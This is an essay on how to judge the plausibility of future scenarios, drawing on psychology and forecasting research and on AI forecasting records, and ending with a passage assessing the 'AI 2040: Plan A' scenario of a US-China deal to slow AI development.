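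Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more likely when they find it easy to imagine. Derek Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes instead that people imagine or explain something by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they look for evidence that supports it and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it.

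Reading a long scenario is a task of this kind, since nobody can follow a chapter about life with AGI in 2032 without supposing that AGI has arrived. Koehler's explanation also suggests that a dull report full of tables could have some of the same effect, because its reader has to accept the assumptions for long enough to understand the results. The effect can last, too. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people remained more confident in a social theory a week after explaining it.

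The usual remedy is to explain how things could turn out differently. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked some participants to explain one possible outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even if it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because participants then began to think of further possibilities on their own. But the effect depended on how plausible they found the second outcome. Someone judging the free AI doctor scenario would therefore gain little from imagining that robots destroy every hospital. It would be better to imagine an excellent AI doctor that costs $30 a month, which most of the world can't afford.

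The remedy doesn't always work. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, review the earlier evidence and call it equivocal. In one study, people who listed reasons for and against their answers became less overconfident in the first experiment but not in the second. In other studies, considering several scenarios tended to lower people's confidence when they wrote the scenarios themselves and raise it when researchers supplied them. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that reading a published set of four futures is a poor substitute for writing your own.

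### When open-minded experts do worse

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. The foxes were generally more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more readily. According to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome moved their probabilities by about 59% of the amount the evidence required, while hedgehogs moved theirs by only 19%.

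Scenario exercises reversed the foxes' advantage over hedgehogs. Tetlock had his experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the country were affected most. They could see how each story might come true, while hedgehogs avoided the mistake by dismissing most of the stories.

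Something similar happens with much simpler questions. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. People find more reasons to believe in a possibility when someone divides it into parts. The true figure was about 92%, so in this case the higher answer was more accurate.

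Working through scenarios can correct an estimate that is too low because people forgot some possibilities. The experts in Tetlock's exercise went wrong by raising one probability without lowering another. A well-informed and open-minded person who reads ten AI scenarios in a month is at particular risk of this. They may give each scenario a 20% chance, for a total of 200%, and nobody notices because the estimates are in different conversations.

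Adding them up takes a minute. More general training in judgement also seems to help. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course of less than an hour in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The course made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of people who didn't take it. It taught several habits, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking the total.

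### Hope affects authors and readers differently

When people describe how they will finish a task, they tend to describe the best case. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 81 students to write about an assignment due within three weeks. Some described the best case, some described the worst case, and the rest described how they would do it. The worst-case stories mentioned about six problems each, and the third group's stories mentioned about one problem for every two stories. The third group rated their stories 8.6 out of 10 for plausibility, while the students who wrote worst-case stories rated theirs 4.2.

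Writing a worst case made no significant difference to what the students then predicted. On average, they expected to finish more than a day before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. About two-thirds finished later than they had predicted.

The worst cases might have been too far-fetched to affect predictions. To check this, the researchers had 98 other students write stories about completing their tax returns, and asked for some of the gloomy stories to be highly likely. Even these had no effect on the writers' own predictions, but the stories did affect other people. Another 98 students each read one story and guessed when its writer had actually sent off the return. Where the researchers knew the true dates, readers of hopeful stories guessed about 20 days before the deadline, when the true figure was 11. Readers of gloomy stories guessed 6 days, when the true figure was 13.

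The readers had also seen the authors' instructions, so they knew that an experimenter had asked for an optimistic story, but it still swayed them. People may therefore not be able to discount a positive scenario just by remembering that its author had to write a happy ending, as everyone in the Future of Life Institute's contest did.

The remedy may also work differently for authors and readers. A company that publishes a hopeful account of its own safety plans is in much the same position as the students with their assignments. If the result carries over, asking its staff to write a pessimistic version won't make them less optimistic, because they will expect to overcome the obstacles. An outside reader will probably take the pessimistic version seriously, perhaps too seriously. The result may not carry over, since the experiments used students, short tasks and fixed deadlines. The researchers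 warn that groups, or organisations with formal methods like Shell's, might behave differently.

In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, people who discussed when they would finish a joint project made more optimistic predictions than people who estimated alone, because the discussion concentrated on how to succeed. Discussion does help with the Linda problem, but that problem, unlike a plan, has a right answer that one person can prove to the others. So having thirty contributors doesn't make a scenario more reliable unless some of them had the job of finding what would go wrong.

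It helps to involve someone who didn't make the plan. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. It also found that people focused on their plans and neglected their past experience, as Kahneman's textbook team did.

An author working alone can try planning in reverse. In the experiments in *Backward planning*, people who worked back from the finished task to the present predicted longer completion times and seemed to notice more obstacles. This favours starting a scenario from a good ending, since working backwards from it may produce a more realistic timetable.

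### Good writing

A scenario can also seem plausible because it is well told. Eidinow and Ramirez, who work in the Oxford tradition of scenario planning, argue that people judge a story partly by whether it feels right, and that this feeling comes from their culture and sense of identity. They call the aesthetics of storytelling a "technology of the plausible", meaning a tool for making a future believable.

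Their first example comes from the Greek historian Herodotus. When the Persians invaded in 480 BC, the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians to trust in their wooden walls. Some thought this meant a thorn hedge that had once surrounded the Acropolis. Professional interpreters thought it meant the fleet, but expected the fleet to lose. The general Themistocles also thought it meant the fleet, but correctly predicted a victory at Salamis. Most Athenians preferred his reading, and Eidinow and Ramirez think this was because it let them act bravely, as they believed Athenians should.

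The other example is Miami Beach in 2014. Scientists predicted that rising seas would ruin the city, but politicians talked of growth and people kept building. Eidinow and Ramirez suggest that the scientists' story was too ugly and too distant to seem plausible.

Both cases have other explanations. Themistocles may have had the better military argument, and a developer who expects to sell a block of flats within three years has little reason to care about the sea level in 2060. We can't separate the effect of beauty from the effects of money, evidence or fear using two interpreted stories. Experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Tešić and Hahn note that research has found particular features of an explanation, such as simplicity, that make people more likely to believe it. Simplicity is partly a matter of style, and a scenario in which one clever treaty solves every problem of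 the 2030s is very simple.

A useful check on an AI scenario is to rewrite the good ending as minutes of a committee meeting and the disappointing alternative as a story with a fisherman, a sunrise and some dialogue. If a reader now prefers the alternative, much of the original preference came from the writing.

Another check is to ask the reader to explain how one step works. Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023) describe the "illusion of explanatory depth": people think they understand everyday things such as zips much better than they do, and often discover this when they try to explain one. This is compatible with the finding that explaining an outcome makes people believe in it more, because the tasks are different. It is easy to explain *why* a country might accept AI inspectors, for example because it fears an accident, but much harder to explain *how* the inspections would work, as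 AI Futures Project found when it wrote about a verified pause. Trying to explain how will more often lower the reader's confidence.

### Why good outcomes can seem too unlikely

Everything so far could apply to frightening scenarios as well as hopeful ones, and may favor the frightening ones. Dan Gardner argues in *Future Babble*, as quoted by Farnam Street, that people overestimate how likely dramatic scenarios are because they are so easy to recall. Disasters are especially easy to recall because they are sudden and make good films. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed many times more.

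Gradual improvements are easy to miss. In 2017 the Gapminder Foundation, which campaigns against misconceptions about the world, asked about 12,000 people in 14 countries how the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had changed over the previous 20 years. Only 7% chose the correct answer, that it had almost halved. There were three options, so random guessing would have scored 33%, which means the errors were systematic. People who don't know about past improvements will find further ones harder to believe in.

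A good future may also seem unlikely because it is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought the disease was *less* likely than students who hadn't tried. Most people can picture a killer robot more easily than an ordinary day in a country where AI does most of the work and everyone is fine. If the same effect applies to stories about AI, a vague description of a good future may make it seem less likely than no description would.

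Some evidence suggests that people distrust good news because it is good. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig found in 2009 that people were more inclined to believe a statistic stated negatively, such as the share of marriages that fail, than the same statistic stated positively. People also prepare themselves for disappointment. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told students that some of them would owe their university more money because of a billing error. Students who were short of money were consistently pessimistic about whether they would get a bill, but better-off students weren't.

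By the same logic, an illustrator who expects AI to take her work might underestimate the probability of a good outcome, while an AI company's staff might overestimate it. The staff also have more control over the outcome, or think they do, and Newby-Clark and colleagues suspect that feeling in control allows people to ignore pessimistic stories. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Bias could account for some of that difference, but so could knowledge, money or different ideas of what counts as positive.

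None of this evidence comes from experiments on positive AI scenarios, so it can't show whether the typical reader overestimates or underestimates their plausibility, or by how much. A fixed correction, such as halving every estimate for a hopeful story, would make some readers less accurate.

### A short procedure

Checks that can catch errors in either direction are safer. The steps below combine remedies from separate experiments, some of which had mixed results, and should take an evening at most.

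1. Before reading the scenario, write down a probability for its outcome, working only from a one-sentence summary. Do the same for the main alternatives and for "something else", so that the total is 100%.
2. After reading it, write the strongest rival story, in which the most likely alternative happens instead. A page is enough, but it should have causes and dates, and the writer should find it believable. Someone who began by thinking the good outcome hopeless should write the best route to it that the author missed.
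3. Reduce the scenario to its outcome and critical assumptions. Ask one person to rate the stripped version and another to rate the full one, without comparing notes. If the full version gets the higher probability, look for the details responsible.
4. Estimate all the outcomes again and add them up.

Suppose a reader does this for AI medical advice in 2036. Before reading, she gives 10% to a free service for nearly everyone, 60% to a good service for people who pay, 20% to a ban in most countries and 10% to something else. Then she reads a moving scenario about the free service and writes a rival story about the paid one. Her new estimates are 25%, 65%, 25% and 15%, which add up to 130%.

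She could divide each number by 1.3, which gives about 19%, 50%, 19% and 12%. The numbers then add up to 100%, but most of the bias remains. The probability of the free service has nearly doubled, and that of the paid one has fallen by ten points although she has no new evidence against it.

She would do better to go back to her original numbers and change them only for reasons she can name. The fisherman in Mombasa isn't a reason, but if she also learned from the scenario that the cost of running such a service is falling much faster than she had thought, she might decide that this is worth five points. She has to take those points from another outcome. Since cheaper computing makes it easier to give the service away, she takes them from the paid version and ends up with 15%, 55%, 20% and 10%.

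## Check what the plausibility test wrongly excludes

Nearly every check so far compares a scenario with something people already know, such as how long treaties take. This comparison helps catch nonsense, but many scholars in futures studies, the academic field that examines ideas about the future, think it is also a flaw. If judges approve only what resembles the world they know, they will reject the surprises that matter most, as NASA's leaders did with private spaceflight. Anyone whose scenario has failed a check can make this complaint, so it helps to know how often it is justified.

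### Dator's rule

Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades, writes in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (1995) that "any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." He argues that new technologies let people do new things and in time change what they value. He therefore expects much of the future to clash with beliefs people formed around older technologies, and to seem stupid or obscene until they get used to it.

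In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) adds that some trends continue from the present and others are cyclical, but the most important ones are new and still barely visible. Neither experience nor schooling prepares people for these new trends.

In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy argued that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had already done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematics and AI, people took this for a joke because he had only two data points. They were right that the argument was weak, but they dismissed its conclusion too, and his date now looks too cautious.

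Ideas that seem ridiculous can also be wrong. In the 1996 essay, Dator wrote that he didn't expect campus-based higher education to survive the 1990s. Universities have far more students now than in 1996.

Even if every useful idea seems ridiculous, most ridiculous ideas may still be useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenarios are useful and all 10 sound ridiculous, but so do 590 others. Then fewer than 2% of the ridiculous-sounding scenarios are useful. So the rule is a reason not to reject a scenario for sounding absurd, but it isn't a reason to believe one. Dator agrees that some ideas deserve ridicule, and writes that futurists have to make the others plausible by finding evidence and working out how they could happen.

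### Who decides what is plausible

Critical futures scholars focus more on who judges plausibility. Fischer and Dannenberg (2021), in *The social construction of futures*, argue that people find a future plausible when it fits the dominant view of the present. Futures Garden's *How Plausibility Shapes the Futures We Can Imagine* explains that, on their account, this filter works before anyone asks whether a future is probable, possible or desirable, so people never raise or debate the futures it removes.

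Some people's common sense also counts for more than others'. Jonas Drechsel, in an essay for the Journal of Futures Studies, gives the example of a ministry official who calls a scenario "too radical to be realistic". Drechsel thinks the official is judging the scenario's legitimacy rather than its logic. *Understanding “plausibility”* treats plausibility as a relation between a scenario and its judges. Drechsel's example adds that judges differ in power, since an official can end the discussion but a nurse usually can't. *‘It’s All about What’s Possible’* examines a case in the German armed forces, where futures researchers decide which scenarios are plausible enough for military leaders to consider.

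The objection is right about authority, but power is a poor guide to who will be wrong. The heads of AI companies are among the most powerful people in the debate, and they forecast recent progress more accurately than most experts did. Someone looking for unfairly neglected views in early 2025 would probably not have started with them.

The claim that the filter works before everything else is also too strong, since people sometimes consider a strange future carefully and then give it low odds. It is hard to measure how often they fail to think of one, because forecasting records include only the questions somebody asked.

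Readers who doubt Fischer and Dannenberg's theory can still use their method, which is to ask who appears in a scenario, who is missing, which causes it assumes and what knowledge it takes for granted. The free AI doctor story mentions patients, regulators and companies, but not the nurses and village health workers who already provide much of the care in poor countries. Fischer and Dannenberg also suggest describing the present in different ways to see which futures make sense under each description. An AI doctor that works without supervision looks reckless if the present is "everyone has a doctor", but if it is "the nearest doctor is a day's walk away", supervision by a physician may be the least believable part of the story.

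Drechsel admits that his approach comes from Western critical theory and may miss other ways of thinking. It also gives readers no way to tell the good ideas that powerful people have ignored from the bad ones, so an official's dislike of a scenario isn't evidence for it.

### Asking for surprises

Scenario planners ask for "plausible" extremes because they hope the word will stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would, but people judge both plausibility and probability by what has happened before. Derbyshire and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, which is to ask people directly for surprises, or things that clash with what they expect. Shackle's potential surprise, by contrast, rates outcomes that somebody has already thought of. Like Shackle, Derbyshire and colleagues want planners to do more than reserve some probability for "something else", and they ask them to name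 as many of those possibilities as they can.

Their procedure keeps the eight stages of a common method called Intuitive Logics and changes one word in the fourth. A health ministry could use it like this:

1. Choose the question. The ministry asks who will provide basic medical care in 2036.
2. List the forces that could affect the answer, such as computing costs, licensing rules and patients' trust.
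3. Link related forces into diagrams of cause and effect, each leading to one outcome. One diagram might lead to the price of an AI consultation, and another to the number of countries that license AI doctors. Nobody decides yet whether these will be high or low.
4. Draw two versions of each diagram, one ending in an extremely high value and one in an extremely low value. The usual instruction is that both must still be plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues ask for *surprising* values instead. A planner who would have said 20 and 90 countries might now say none and 190.
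5. Rank the diagrams by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they matter to the question, and keep the top two.
6. Combine the two outcomes in a grid with four boxes. In one box, consultations cost almost nothing but no country allows them.
7. Note the main features of the world in each box.
8. Write a story for each box that explains how its outcomes came about.

The change moves the plausibility test from stage 4 to stage 8. A planner who had to apply it at stage 4 would probably never consider the box in which AI doctors are cheap but banned. At stage 8, someone has to explain that box and may well come up with a large black market in medical advice, which a ministry ought to think about.

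The experiment tested only stage 4. Its 264 participants all had degrees and spent about 20 minutes on it online. They saw that a typical British home cost £264,244 in August 2021 and gave a high and a low price for a year later. The table shows rough averages across the researchers' simple and complex diagrams.

| Kind of value requested | Average low answer | Average high answer |
|---|---|---|
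| Probable | £232,000 | £307,000 |
| Plausible | £222,000 | £313,000 |
| Surprising | £191,000 | £385,000 |

The house-price result is clear, but the Covid result is less convincing. Among people who saw the simple diagram, the gap between high and low answers averaged nearly 40,000 deaths for "surprising" and about 4,000 for "plausible", but the answers varied so much that a few enormous ones probably explain most of the difference. Among people who saw the complex diagram, the gap was slightly smaller for "surprising" than for "plausible".

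A wider range isn't always more useful. The average British house price in August 2022 was about £296,000, which is inside even the "probable" range. One year is weak evidence, since people consider extremes to prepare for unusual years. The experiment measured how far people stretched their estimates, not whether this helped them make better decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that a real exercise can last several days and involves groups of people who know the subject.

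### AI results that forecasters thought unlikely

AI is a good test of the criticism because many forecasters wrote down their doubts before the results came in. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked 169 experts and superforecasters, among other questions, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the odds that participants had given to this result and to the scores that AI later achieved in three standard tests.

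| What happened | Superforecasters' odds | Experts' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The first row alone doesn't prove that the forecasters made a mistake. If the four results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. But faster general progress in AI makes all four more likely, so the four misses mostly reflect one mistake, which was underestimating that progress.

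Forecasters had made this mistake before. In a similar contest run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, they expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022. The actual score was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year of his contests, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

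People had good reason to doubt that AI would do well at the Olympiad. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that no AI system could earn a single point in 2023. A year later, Google DeepMind's systems were one point short of gold. A set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI had a similar history. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), scores had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 system scored about 76%.

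AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 was a bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the newsletter Understanding AI reported, followed in November. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but even he had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had assumed that AI would find it much harder to come up with new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers.

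Other doubts were probably right at first but quickly went out of date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close to competing (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky, whose forecast proved more accurate, put it at only 16% or a little more. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously even though he thought it probably wouldn't happen. A panel that discarded everything below 20% would have discarded his forecast too.

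### When the doubters were right

A list of surprising successes makes past doubt look less reasonable than it was. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled, and only the prediction of Olympiad gold had come true. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also failed.

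Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't provide a base rate, and some of those that failed may only have been too early. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. But if a scenario has a deadline, a delay can make it wrong.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their own forecast, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, they had expected the best score on a test of fixing software bugs to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

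Outside AI, participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. (Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which favours such a rule.)

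The doubters' forecasts were least accurate for tests with clear right answers, and more accurate where somebody had to build machines or reorganise a profession. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or total economic output by now. There are exceptions, since the bug-fixing scores rose slowly and AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. Still, the pattern is a reason to be more lenient with a scenario's claims about what AI will be able to do than with its claims about how soon hospitals will use it.

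### Why there has to be a screen

Critics of the plausibility test still need some way to screen scenarios, because nobody has time to consider them all. Six countries, for example, form 15 pairs, and each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. A government might prepare properly for five of them. If its planners refuse to choose by plausibility, they will still choose somehow, perhaps by which story is the most exciting or which one the minister likes, and that is no fairer to unfamiliar futures.

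A scenario also has to be somewhat familiar for people to understand it at all. Drechsel, following Fischer and Dannenberg, accepts that a proposed future has to overlap with ideas people already have.

### Screen the set as well as each scenario

Choosing only the most plausible scenarios tends to produce near-duplicates. Suppose a ministry's panel rates stories about basic medical care in 2036. An AI doctor that costs $30 a month gets 9 out of 10, a cheaper one with advertising gets 8, and one paid for by employers also gets 8. A free AI doctor gets 6, a worldwide ban gets 5, and a world where constant monitoring replaces visits to the doctor gets 3. The top four include three versions of the same paid service. If the panel keeps only the best of those three, its four stories can also include the ban and the monitoring, and the ministry learns more from them.

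So each scenario should pass a fairly lenient test, and then the set should pass a test for diversity. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) offers an early version of the second test. It sorts ideas about the future into four types: growth continues, society collapses, people accept limits for the sake of something they value more (which Dator calls discipline), or society changes beyond recognition. Dator wants planners to consider all four equally because he thinks they are equally probable in the long run. He offers no real evidence for that, but none is needed, since people can give four futures equal attention without believing they are equally likely. The types also help spot narrow sets. For example, the worldbuilding contest's fixed rules excluded collapse from every entry.

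In Dator's exercise, each group receives one future and must imagine living in it before discussing how probable it is. This keeps participants from instantly dismissing unfamiliar futures. But imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, so participants should write down their probability estimates beforehand.

*Polyscene* automates the search for diverse stories. The analyst chooses the outcomes that matter and describes which events can happen. The software finds one story for each combination of outcomes that it can reach within a set number of events. In one test, the researchers gave it the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It produced eight stories, and five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one of them. Those five pairs included all three that went to war in reality by January 2026.

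Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But nobody would pick at random when some of the countries were already enemies, and the researchers chose the countries and the rules after the wars had started. A second test, on shipping, included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. Software like this can combine events in ways that people overlook, but it can only use events that someone has entered.

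### Keep a record of what you reject

The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) describes a separate category, "preposterous", for futures that people judge impossible or certain never to happen. Labelling these futures keeps them on the list, so somebody can return to them when the evidence changes.

A useful record includes who rejected the scenario, when and why, and a development that would make them reconsider. The entries below are invented, but the first two are based on real events.

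| Rejected scenario | Reason | Reconsider if | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies fly astronauts (NASA managers, 2006) | No company has put a person into orbit | A company delivers cargo to the space station | Yes, in 2012 |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 (forecasters, 2022) | AI can't solve Olympiad problems | An AI system reaches the standard of any medal | Yes, in 2024 |
| Constant monitoring replaces visits to the doctor by 2036 (health ministry, 2026) | Too many false alarms | A large trial catches serious illness earlier without sending more healthy people for tests | Not yet |

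The first entry would have given NASA eight years' warning before SpaceX flew its astronauts, and the second would have given forecasters one year. Choosing the right signpost is easy in hindsight, so real records will work less well than these. Asking for a signpost still helps, because a judge who can't name anything that would change their mind may not have a reason for rejecting the scenario. For claims about what AI can do, somebody should reread the list every few months.

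## A full assessment of one scenario: AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal to slow down AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its release post, the project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". It also published its own odds that the plan will happen, which are low, and dozens of people reacted to the plan within weeks, so we have plenty of material for a full test.

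### The story

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and everyone stops training new models while the existing ones keep running. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the arrangement, now called the Consortium.

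Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The Consortium slows down whenever it isn't confident that AI is safe. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, but not their customers' conversations. Firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. Progress also stays reversible, through an arrangement that "AI 2040: Plan A" calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first.

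Even this slower path is very fast. Economic output grows by about 50% in 2032. In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses there while people and AI systems work on alignment. In 2040 regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

"AI 2040: Plan A" keeps changing, so any figure quoted from it needs a date. In the July text, the yearly payment to every American from the new wealth starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In the October text, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035.

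### What it predicts and what it recommends

"AI 2040: Plan A" recommends its plan rather than predicting that it will be carried out, but the effects it describes are predictions. So the fact that Washington probably won't adopt the plan doesn't count against the scenario, but a reason to think the deal would fall apart in 2033 would.

China's acceptance is harder to classify as a prediction or a recommendation. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices because the exercise requires it, while other countries behave naturally and cheat when it benefits them. By his account, China's acceptance is a prediction, but it is also part of what Plan A recommends.

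Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that it is hard to tell which parts are targets and which are included for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up of responses, reports that many readers had the same trouble. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, pointed them to a supplement that separates the two. The supplement helps, but few readers of the main story will look it up.

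AI 2040: Plan A also assumes that companies will build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years unless somebody stops them, and nobody in the scenario can choose whether that is true. If it is false, Plan A would have large downsides and little benefit, and Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that he would join the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's position if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He has no idea which is true. Much of the disagreement over Plan A is about this premise, which the six assumptions below take for granted.

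### Both governments want a deal

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that America seek a deal, without arguing that it will want one, but does argue that China will. In the scenario, China is behind in AI and falling further behind, so an enforced tie suits it, and its leaders also worry about unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the most detailed critiques, doubts that China will see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists fields in which China leads, including batteries, power stations and industrial robots. If China doesn't expect to decline, it may not accept extremely intrusive inspections to avoid doing so. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal but give the United States more reason to want one. That is fair, but the plan needs both governments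 to want a deal in the same year.

The deal's terms might also be a problem. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, America's share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. America gives up most of its lead, and China still ends up behind. Two of the commenters Mowshowitz quotes think China would refuse any deal that left it behind, and one adds that America would insist on staying ahead. If so, no terms would satisfy both. Mowshowitz answers that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure was great enough. That is true, but other agreements that looked impossible never happened.

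Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that he may regret that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States is more likely to get a deal if it regulates its own companies first. He was also encouraged when more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Their support makes the politics a little easier, but it doesn't do much to show whether China would agree to a deal.

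### Inspectors can find nearly all the chips

This assumption has the best evidence. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. In the story, companies declare their purchases, analysts compare the lists with the sellers' records, and satellites find some of the missing chips. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Alexander separately estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and he thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, put the equipment's cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

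The main doubt is what somebody could do with the hidden 1%. In *Plan A*'s list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) admits that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very unsure. Openness may also help someone who cheats. A reader commented on the scenario's Alignment Forum page that publishing all research makes it harder to keep AI secure from hackers, and that nobody can undo the publication later.

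AI 2040: Plan A replies that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so few chips. That claim depends heavily on how much a lack of computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, the explosion would take about six times as long, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare about three times. Suppose a secret project has a hundredth of the computing power that would allow an intelligence explosion in one year. It would need 36 years on Larsen's figure but only nine on Kokotajlo's, which is less than the roughly eleven years the deal has to last.

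### The deal lasts until 2040

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, made the most serious criticism of the deal's stability. Plan A holds back software but lets the number of chips keep growing. By his reading of Plan A's figures, the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then broke down, everyone could race much faster. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. On that assumption, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Kokotajlo's lower figure, it would still take under five days in 2040.

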